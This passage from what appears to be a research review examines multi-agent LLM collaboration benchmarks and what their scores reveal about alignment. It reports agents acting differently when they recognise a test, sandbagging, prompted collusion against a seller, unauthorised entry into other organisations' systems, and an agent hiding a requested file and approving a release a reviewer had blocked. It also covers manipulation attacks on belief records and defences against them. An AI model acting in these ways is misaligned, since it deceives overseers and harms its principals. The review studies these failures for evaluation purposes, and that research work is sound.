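HiddenBench scores from separate papers cannot show which method is better, because results for the same model vary too much between papers. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 64.2% in CoSIR's tests, but Babu and colleagues report 14.9% for it in ordinary discussion, probably because prompts, reasoning settings or scoring differed. That gap is more than four times CoSIR's gain from training.

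### Giving agents a record of beliefs

In *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, Chen, Liu and Amato (2026) train agents to keep track of the task and their partner. Their method, BCMAAC, adds a small network to each agent. Every turn, the network uses a structured summary of what the agent has seen and heard to update a belief record, which it passes to the language model. The record is a list of numbers, so people cannot read it as they can the written beliefs in CoBel-World.

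During training, the simulator supplies the truth. The network learns to predict hidden facts, such as which supports for a bridge are safe, and what type of action the partner will take. A central "critic" sees both agents' records and estimates the team's future reward, *V*. Each turn then receives credit of

*r* + *γV*(after) − *V*(before),

where *r* is the immediate reward and *γ* discounts later ones. With *γ* = 0.9, a turn that earns nothing immediately but raises the estimate from 4 to 6 receives 0.9 × 6 − 4 = 1.4. After training, the agents work without the critic.

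The researchers trained Qwen3-4B separately for each of six two-agent tasks. The comparisons are a single trained agent and MAAC, which trains a pair with a central critic but no belief records:

| Task | Training / test examples | Single agent | MAAC | BCMAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering resources in Minecraft | 7 / 7 | 70.1 | 78.4 | 92.8 |
| Building a bridge in Minecraft | 6 / 3 | 30.1 | 80.6 | 94.4 |
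| Searching in two languages | 120 / 30 | 51.9 | 45.1 | 53.2 |
| Combining passages and tables | 30 / 15 | 19.7 | 47.6 | 58.5 |
| Operating a simulated phone | 25 / 15 | 55.8 | 59.2 | 77.5 |
| Managing files | 22 / 13 | 66.9 | 58.9 | 73.0 |

BCMAAC did best on every task, but the bridge result comes from only three test maps, too few to show how it would do on other maps. MAAC's pairs did worse than a single agent on two tasks. One was file management, where one agent can only read and the other can only write, so splitting the work mainly adds a handover.

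Training the network to predict only the hidden facts, or only the partner's actions, gave results between those of MAAC and the full method. But every version with a belief record also received the structured summary. A version with the summary and no prediction training would show how much the learned beliefs add. The researchers report the pairs' success but not how often the predicted beliefs were correct, which would be a more direct test.

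### What each approach assumes

Consilience needs a fixed list of possible answers and a central program that can query every agent for its private beliefs. Two companies whose agents negotiate with each other might not accept such a program. Consilience also needs new calibration discussions whenever the model, prompts or controller changes.

Correcting probabilities requires a short list of actions and solved examples from the same kind of task. The correction is fitted to one model's biases, so it may worsen messages from a partner with different biases.

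BCMAAC makes the strongest assumptions. It needs a simulator with access to the ground truth, a central critic during training and messages in a fixed format. In most of its tasks, the agents also have set roles, such as inspecting a phone's settings or changing them. These conditions are realistic for a company that builds both agents for one job.

CoSIR requires a central trainer and a task in which a program can assign a value to every fact. After training, its agents write ordinary text and need no controller, so they are the easiest to move to a new task.

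### Tests of a general gain

A test in a **new domain** should change the subject, the form of the answer and how the information is divided. New HiddenBench stories change only the subject. SplitQA is a better test of CoSIR because agents trained to choose among options have to write their own answers.

Testing with **unfamiliar partners** matters because copies of a model can learn habits that only they understand. A tester can pair the agent with another company's model that hasn't had the same training, and compare the pair's results before and after the agent is trained.

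**Larger groups** should work on the same problem with the same facts, as in the earlier comparisons of group size. A method that works for two agents may rely on each agent knowing that the other must hold the missing fact.

Misleading teammates show whether an agent has learned to evaluate information or just to accept it. Some games should include a member who confidently reports a false fact, and others a lone dissenter who is right, so that an agent can't succeed in both by trusting everyone or trusting nobody.

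**Solo ability** should stay the same, both on ordinary tests and when one agent has all the facts of the collaborative task. If training raises a group's score from 60% to 70% but also raises the solo score with all the facts from 80% to 90%, the agents may have become better at reasoning rather than at collaborating.

| Test | Consilience | Corrected probabilities | CoSIR | BCMAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
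| New domain | Travel plans | No, mazes of the same kind | Seven other tasks | No, new examples of each training task |
| Unfamiliar partners | Mixed models under one controller | No | Not in the main results | No |
| Larger groups | No, three or four agents | No, two agents | Not in the main results | No, two agents |
| Misleading teammates | No | Simulated bias only | Peer influence in BenchForm | No |
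| Solo ability | Models unchanged | Models unchanged | Within 0.8 points on three tests | Not reported |

Babu and colleagues also trained the small-network controller on five HiddenBench tasks and tested it on the other 60. It averaged 73%, compared with 77% for a version trained on all the tasks. The controller therefore does not need to have seen a particular story in training, but the 60 tasks have the same structure as the five it was trained on.

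In their mixed groups, the same four models scored between 88% and 97% with fixed rules, depending on which model received which private facts. Testers should therefore rotate the roles before concluding that a new partner helps or hurts. Scores for groups made up mostly of small models fell to 59% when a language model could call the vote.

Shi and colleagues made small trained models overconfident and pulled their reports towards the previous speaker's. The correction recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, but it was learned from labelled examples and the bias was fixed. A teammate that is usually honest and occasionally lies would be much harder to correct for. CoSIR gained only 0.6 to 3.3 points on BenchForm, and TalkHier, a structured workflow that needs no training, did better there with all three models.

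### When forcing disclosure is the right choice

HiddenBench tests whether agents volunteer facts that their teammates lack. A protocol that makes every agent post its private fact removes the need to volunteer it, leaving a task close to the full-information control. Consilience's repeated requests for evidence and HiddenBench's own exchange-then-decide protocol partly have the same effect. A high score under such rules shows that the system works on these tasks, but not that its agents would recognise what to share without the rules.

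For a team that needs correct decisions, this may not matter. If three agents check a contract and each one's findings fit on a page, requiring each agent to post them all takes little effort and is more reliable than letting the agents choose which to mention. The team should test the system with the rule in place, because that is how it will run. A developer comparing models for use in many systems should also test them without the rule.

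Forced disclosure is only a partial solution when agents know too much to post or must keep some of it confidential. Four agents with one private fact each can share everything in four short messages. With 500 facts each, they would have to post 2,000, and the important ones could get lost. If the rule instead allows each agent five facts, the agent again has to work out which ones its teammates need. A tester can find where forced disclosure stops helping by adding irrelevant private facts until the protocol does no better than ordinary discussion.

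## What a score does and does not show about alignment

A benchmark score shows how well a group of agents completed a task. Whether the agents would also pursue the aims that their developers and users intend is a separate question, and some scores bear on it more than others. Four properties are easy to confuse here:

- **Competence at sharing:** the agent notices what its teammates lack and tells them clearly.
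- **Responsiveness to evidence:** it changes its beliefs when the evidence supports a change.
- **Resistance to unsupported pressure:** it keeps its beliefs when others merely disagree or repeat themselves.
- **Faithfulness to the intended aim:** it does what its developers and users want, even when it could gain by doing something else.

An agent can have some of these without the others. One that never changes its mind resists all pressure but also ignores evidence.

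HiddenBench, the mazes and the divided menus mainly measure sharing. Heng's altered records and Bezerra and Yamazaki's robot reports measure responsiveness. BenchForm measures resistance, as does comparing what agents say in public and in private. None of these tasks measures faithfulness. Yao and colleagues' negotiation game comes closest because its agents can break their promises. But each agent is told to complete its own project, so it may break a promise because it is following its instructions.

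These tasks don't test faithfulness, mainly because in most of them the agents succeed or fail together. In the evacuation story, an agent has a reason to mention the dam whether it aims to protect the residents, only to get a high score, or to be trusted with more authority later. Since all three aims lead to the same action, a right answer doesn't show which aim an agent has. Testing faithfulness requires a situation in which the intended aim and some other aim call for different actions.

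### Failures that harm users whatever the aim

An assistant can harm its users without having bad goals. Suppose three agents check a contract. One suspects that a clause is unenforceable but drops the point when the others disagree. Another presents a guess as a fact, and the third relies on a law that has been repealed. The client then signs a bad contract, even if all three agents were trying to help. Anyone who relies on such a team has good reason to care about these tests.

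Users often cannot catch such failures. Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Alignment*, list ten problems in how language models convey knowledge, including poorly judged refusals, vague hedging and excessive agreement. They cite an experiment in which people trusted an answer more when it included citations, even random ones.

They also give each user a number from 0 to 1, where 0 means the user cares most about avoiding false statements and 1 means the user wants as much information as possible. The right amount of caution therefore depends on the user, and a benchmark that rewards one fixed amount will misjudge some assistants. But an assistant that follows users' preferences without limit can end up accepting their mistakes.

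Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy (2026) argue in *Frictive Policy Optimization for LLMs* that training contributes to these failures. In their view, methods such as DPO train a model to pick the best response on the assumption that it should always give one, so they treat a clarifying question or a refusal as a poor answer. This criticism applies more to typical training data than to DPO itself, since Nath and colleagues used DPO to train one of their interveners.

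Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy propose that a model first choose a type of action, such as answering, clarifying, checking a premise, challenging it or refusing, and only then choose its words. Each turn is worth

task reward − *λ* × cost of intervening − *η* × risk,

where *λ* and *η* are weights and later turns count for less. Suppose a client asks an assistant to check "the contract" when there are two versions. Checking the right one is worth 10, and both weights are 1. Guessing earns 5 on average and carries a risk of 4, for a total of 1. Asking costs 1 now and earns 10 on the next turn, which counts for 0.9 as much, for a total of 8. The assistant should ask.

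A test of such behaviour also needs cases in which the assistant should not intervene. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhu and colleagues trained several assistants to decide when to question a partner in the map task. One intervened in all 278 test cases, although it should have done so in only 120. Its precision was therefore 43% and its recall 100%, for an F1 of 0.60. The other trained assistants were more selective, but none scored above 0.42. Zhu and colleagues recognise this result as a failure, but someone who saw only the F1 scores would have judged the assistant that always intervened to be the best of those trained.

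### The same skills can serve an unwanted aim

The task reward in Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy's formula is set outside the formula, so an assistant helping to forge a contract could also score well by asking which version to forge. Their risk term is meant to cover such cases, since it includes safety hazards and conflicts of values, but someone has to decide what counts as either. In the map-task version, the component named after value conflict measures whether two people have different landmarks in mind, so an assistant can do well on it without having its values tested.

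Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, show that agents can collaborate well for a bad purpose. In a simulated car market, they prompted the buyers' agents to work together against the seller. Some models did so in almost every market, sharing information, agreeing which of them should bid and holding back competing offers. Others consistently refused. One buyer's agent told another what car its client wanted, but would not reveal the client's price limit or stop bidding. A test that counted shared facts would rank this agent below the ones that colluded. No model colluded without the prompt, so the experiment shows how models respond to the suggestion, not that they would collude unprompted.

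Shekkizhar and colleagues also point to recent real-world incidents in which agents entered other organisations' systems without authorisation while pursuing their tasks. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse their work, since people could use a program that detects misunderstandings to exploit them instead of repairing them.

A capable agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a faithful agent passes a test 95% of the time, while an unfaithful agent passes 95% of the time when it recognises the test and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If the unfaithful agent recognises the test half the time, it passes 57.5% of the time overall, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 in favour of faithfulness. If it always recognises the test, the ratio is 1 and a pass is not evidence of faithfulness.

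Many benchmarks are easy for agents to recognise because their tasks are public and follow a fixed pattern. Shekkizhar and colleagues tagged remarks in which agents mentioned being evaluated, but this cannot catch an agent that does not mention its suspicion. A tester can run the same decision once as an obvious test and once inside realistic work. Worse behaviour in the realistic version is a warning sign, but if the agent behaves the same in both, its behaviour may be genuine or it may have recognised both as tests.

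The two sides disagree partly about what should count as alignment. If it means pursuing the intended aims, an agent that tries to help and fails is incompetent but not misaligned. An agent that gives in when others disagree is harder to classify, because it may judge evidence badly or it may have learned in training to seek approval, an aim its users did not intend. Comparing its public and private answers helps to distinguish these, since an agent that agrees only in public has not been persuaded. Tests that pressure an agent to agree can therefore reveal something about its aims that a test of information sharing with a common reward cannot.

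### Three reasons for withholding a fact

Suppose three agents choose vaccine refrigerators for a clinic whose storeroom reaches 35°C in summer. Only the maintenance agent has a report showing that the cheapest model fails above 30°C. It says nothing, and the clinic buys that model. The agent may have missed the report's importance, followed an instruction to keep the report private, or stayed silent because it gained from the purchase.

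Three variants can tell these explanations apart. Each differs from a control in one respect:

| Version | Instructions explain why the report matters | Clinic's rule on sharing the report | Agent's rating rises if the cheapest model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Yes | Allowed | No |
| Unmarked fact | No | Allowed | No |
| Private fact | Yes | Forbidden | No |
| Rewarded silence | Yes | Allowed | Yes |

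In every version, the agent has the same facts, including the storeroom's temperature, and the clinic says it wants refrigerators that keep the vaccines safe. In the version with the unmarked fact, the agent has to connect the temperature with the report on its own.

Suppose the agent discloses the problem in 95% of control games. The other versions could then show the following:

- **Disclosure falls to 50% when nobody marks the fact.** This suggests that the agent often misses the report's importance. The tester can check by asking a copy of the agent privately which fact matters most. If the copy names the report, the agent noticed it and kept quiet for another reason.
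- **Disclosure falls to 2% when the clinic forbids it.** This suggests that the agent follows the confidentiality rule, but not that following it is right. The tester should look at what the agent does instead. It could object to the purchase without giving its reason, or privately warn the manager who set the rule. Voting for the cheapest model is worse, and claiming to know of no problem is a lie.
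- **Disclosure falls to 70% when silence raises its rating.** This is evidence against faithfulness, because the agent withheld something that its client needed and allowed it to share.

The last result needs one more check because a language model cannot spend a bonus and may read the rating as another instruction. The tester can state that the clinic's needs come first, and add a version in which the rating rises when the clinic avoids a faulty model. If disclosure then returns to 95%, the reward explains why the agent withheld information. The mention of a rating may have distracted the agent if disclosure stays at 70%.

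If disclosure is already low in the control, the cause is something other than the reward for silence, such as a turn limit or a general reluctance to speak. If disclosure stays at 95% when the agent is rewarded for silence, the agent was faithful under that reward in that story. A larger reward, or one the agent discovers for itself, might have a different effect.

An agent may also have several reasons to stay silent at once. If it gains from silence, it may cite a confidentiality rule as an excuse. A tester can check for this by including both the reward and the rule, then lifting the rule. An agent that was only following the rule should now speak, while one that wanted the reward may stay silent. Detecting a fall in disclosure from 95% to 85% takes about 140 independent stories per version.

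### When agents work for different people

Most of the benchmarks described so far give the agents a common goal. Shekkizhar and colleagues, whose study appeared in October 2026, examined agents that act for different principals, meaning the people or organisations they represent. Each agent has its own documents, tools and instructions, which the others cannot see. The researchers collected more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, including legal work, customer records, security incidents and contract negotiations. They used 2026 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and sorted what went wrong into 20 types of failure:

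| Category | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and delegation | 5 | An agent never contacts a colleague that has a document it needs |
| Shared facts and records | 5 | An agent reports a document as unavailable without asking for it |
| Verification | 4 | An agent notices a contradiction but acts as if it had not |
| Conduct | 6 | An agent reveals something its principal wanted to keep private |

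In the last example, wrongful disclosure, an agent fails by sharing too much, whereas hidden-profile tasks assume that sharing more is nearly always better. In one negotiation, a software vendor's agent and a customer's agent settled a dispute over poor service. Both filed the same $24,000 credit, and the settlement passed all ten outcome checks. But the vendor's agent had revealed a confidential finding about the cause of one incident to justify refusing credit for it. A separate judge of the messages gave it 4 out of 10 for disclosure. Higher numbers seem to mean worse breaches, since a seller that revealed the lowest price it would accept got a 9, in a deal that also had a perfect outcome score.

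Withholding information is just as ambiguous. A negotiator that keeps its client's price limit secret is doing its job. But in a simulated software release, an agent privately instructed to conceal a problem withheld a file that a security reviewer had requested, then approved the release even though the reviewer had blocked it. The run still scored 0.88, because the score averages checks on what each agent filed. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore judge conduct against both the principal's interests and the rules of the process, so obeying an instruction can count as a failure.

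Some false statements look like deception but may be carelessness. One agent wrote in a legal memo that a commitment letter was unavailable for review, although a colleague had it. According to the logs, the agent never contacted that colleague. Without the logs, a reader could not tell whether the agent had asked and received no answer, had not thought to ask, or was lying. In the refrigerator test, logs would show whether the maintenance agent had opened the report.

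The researchers found no case in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, though agents sometimes compared a claim with documents they already had. One shopping agent noticed that a merchant's claim of low stock conflicted with a public shipping record and asked about it, but then gave up on the purchase even though the tents it wanted were in the warehouse.

The taxonomy is better evidence that these failures happen than of how often they happen. Software agents did much of the tagging, and people checked only part of it. Models from different companies ran in different surrounding programs, so a difference in their results may come from the model or the program. One of the main conclusions is too strong. The researchers write that agents contact others only when the task explicitly directs them to, but in one of the study's transcripts an agent notices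 that four documents are missing and asks a colleague for them, although the task did not say who had them.

### Auditable belief updates

When a team of agents fails, investigators need to know which message changed an agent's belief and whether it should have. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping each agent's beliefs in a record outside the model. Here, a belief is a claim that the system stores and uses to guide its actions, whatever the model may "believe". Each entry includes the belief's strength, the agent's uncertainty, the evidence and the reliability of its source.

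When a message arrives, a language model proposes a change to the record. A program traces the evidence to its origin, so five messages that repeat one source count as one. It then accepts the change, reduces it, holds it for checking or rejects it. The largest change it allows is

*η* × *Q* × (1 − *u*) × (1 − *r*),

where *η* sets the scale, *Q* is the quality of the evidence, *u* is the agent's uncertainty about the claim, and *r* measures signs of manipulation, such as urgency or appeals to authority. With *η* = 1 and *u* = 0.2, a well-sourced report (*Q* = 0.9, *r* = 0.1) can change a belief by up to 0.65. An urgent rumour (*Q* = 0.5, *r* = 0.6) can change it by only 0.16.

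This formula's treatment of uncertainty is questionable because it allows less change in belief when an agent is less sure, even though an unsure agent usually has the most to learn from good evidence. With *u* = 0.9, even the well-sourced report could change the belief by only 0.08.

The most informative experiment used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model. Over four rounds, sources tried to build up a belief that the evidence did not support, for example by repeating themselves or by slowly changing the meaning of a claim. Other sources made legitimate corrections:

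| Safeguard | Unsupported updates accepted, of 240 | Legitimate updates wrongly blocked, of 219 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 0 |
| List of verified sources | 24 | 0 |
| Classifier trained on source data | 20 | 10 |
| Proposed system without two of its checks | 74 | 0 |
| Full proposed system | 0 | 0 |

The two checks detect sources with a common origin and beliefs that are stronger than the accumulated evidence supports. Without them, the rest of the system blocked nothing, partly because the researchers matched the misleading and legitimate messages on apparent evidence and reliability. They also built the attacks around the weaknesses that the two checks address, so the perfect result may not hold for other kinds of attack. On a simpler test of attacks through tools and memory, a list of trusted tools did as well as the full system.

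The system also reduced the share of deceptive responses to prompts with images from 68% to 8%, while blocking 2.5% of harmless ones. It had the most trouble with sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Two automatic judges agreed on only 55% of the sandbagging cases, so the measurement of sandbagging is itself unreliable. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to use the system to detect hidden aims.

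*Belief Engine*, by Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), uses a simpler update rule whose results anyone can recalculate. Each new argument for a claim multiplies the claim's odds by 1 + *s* × *u*, and each new argument against it divides them by that amount. Here *s* is the argument's strength and *u* is how open the agent is to new evidence. With *s* = 0.8 and *u* = 0.5, one argument for a claim raises even odds to 1.4 to 1, a probability of about 58%.

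The program keeps only the stronger of two similar arguments on the same side, so that repeating an argument doesn't give it more weight. But it judges similarity only by what the arguments say, so reports of the same memory leak from two independent tools would count once, even though the second report adds real evidence. The other system avoids this problem by tracing evidence to its origin.

Yang and colleagues also used the rule to predict how 2,495 people's opinions changed in online discussions. On a scale from −1 to 1, its typical error was 0.466, compared with 0.489 for assuming nobody changed their mind. The improvement is small, partly because more than half the participants did not change their stance.

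The rule calculates the agent's stance, and the language model is told to express it. Yang and colleagues therefore say they can audit the stance they impose, but not how the model itself forms beliefs. An agent's actions could depend on something missing from the record. Even a complete and accurate record would show why an agent believes something, but not what it intends to do with the belief. For example, an agent planning to mislead its teammates could have excellent evidence about what they are likely to accept. Li, Wang and colleagues' system also estimates which beliefs are open to manipulation, and the researchers warn that a platform could misuse such estimates to influence people.

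### What each result can support

| Result | Claim it can support | Extra evidence needed | Claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score on a hidden profile or divided puzzle | The agents share what their teammates need | Full-information and no-communication controls, new tasks, unfamiliar partners | They would share the same facts if silence paid |
| Beliefs change with evidence and stay put without it | The agents respond to evidence | A record of what each agent had read, and a reference for what it should have concluded | They report their beliefs honestly |
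| Few answers change when teammates merely disagree | The agents resist unsupported pressure | Cases in which a good argument should change their minds | They would refuse an instruction to deceive |
| The agent asks useful clarifying questions | It notices unclear requests | Cases in which it should answer without asking | It wants what the user wants |
| The agent discloses a fact although silence pays | It kept to its client's aim under that reward | Other rewards and stories, realistic versions, logs of what it read | It will stay faithful when it recognises no test or has more to gain |
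| The agent keeps a confidential fact private | It follows confidentiality rules | A judgement of whether the rule was legitimate, and of what the agent did instead | Its silence served everyone affected |
| Every recorded belief has traceable evidence | The recorded updates followed the stated rule | Checks that the agent's actions match the record | The record contains the model's real beliefs or aims |
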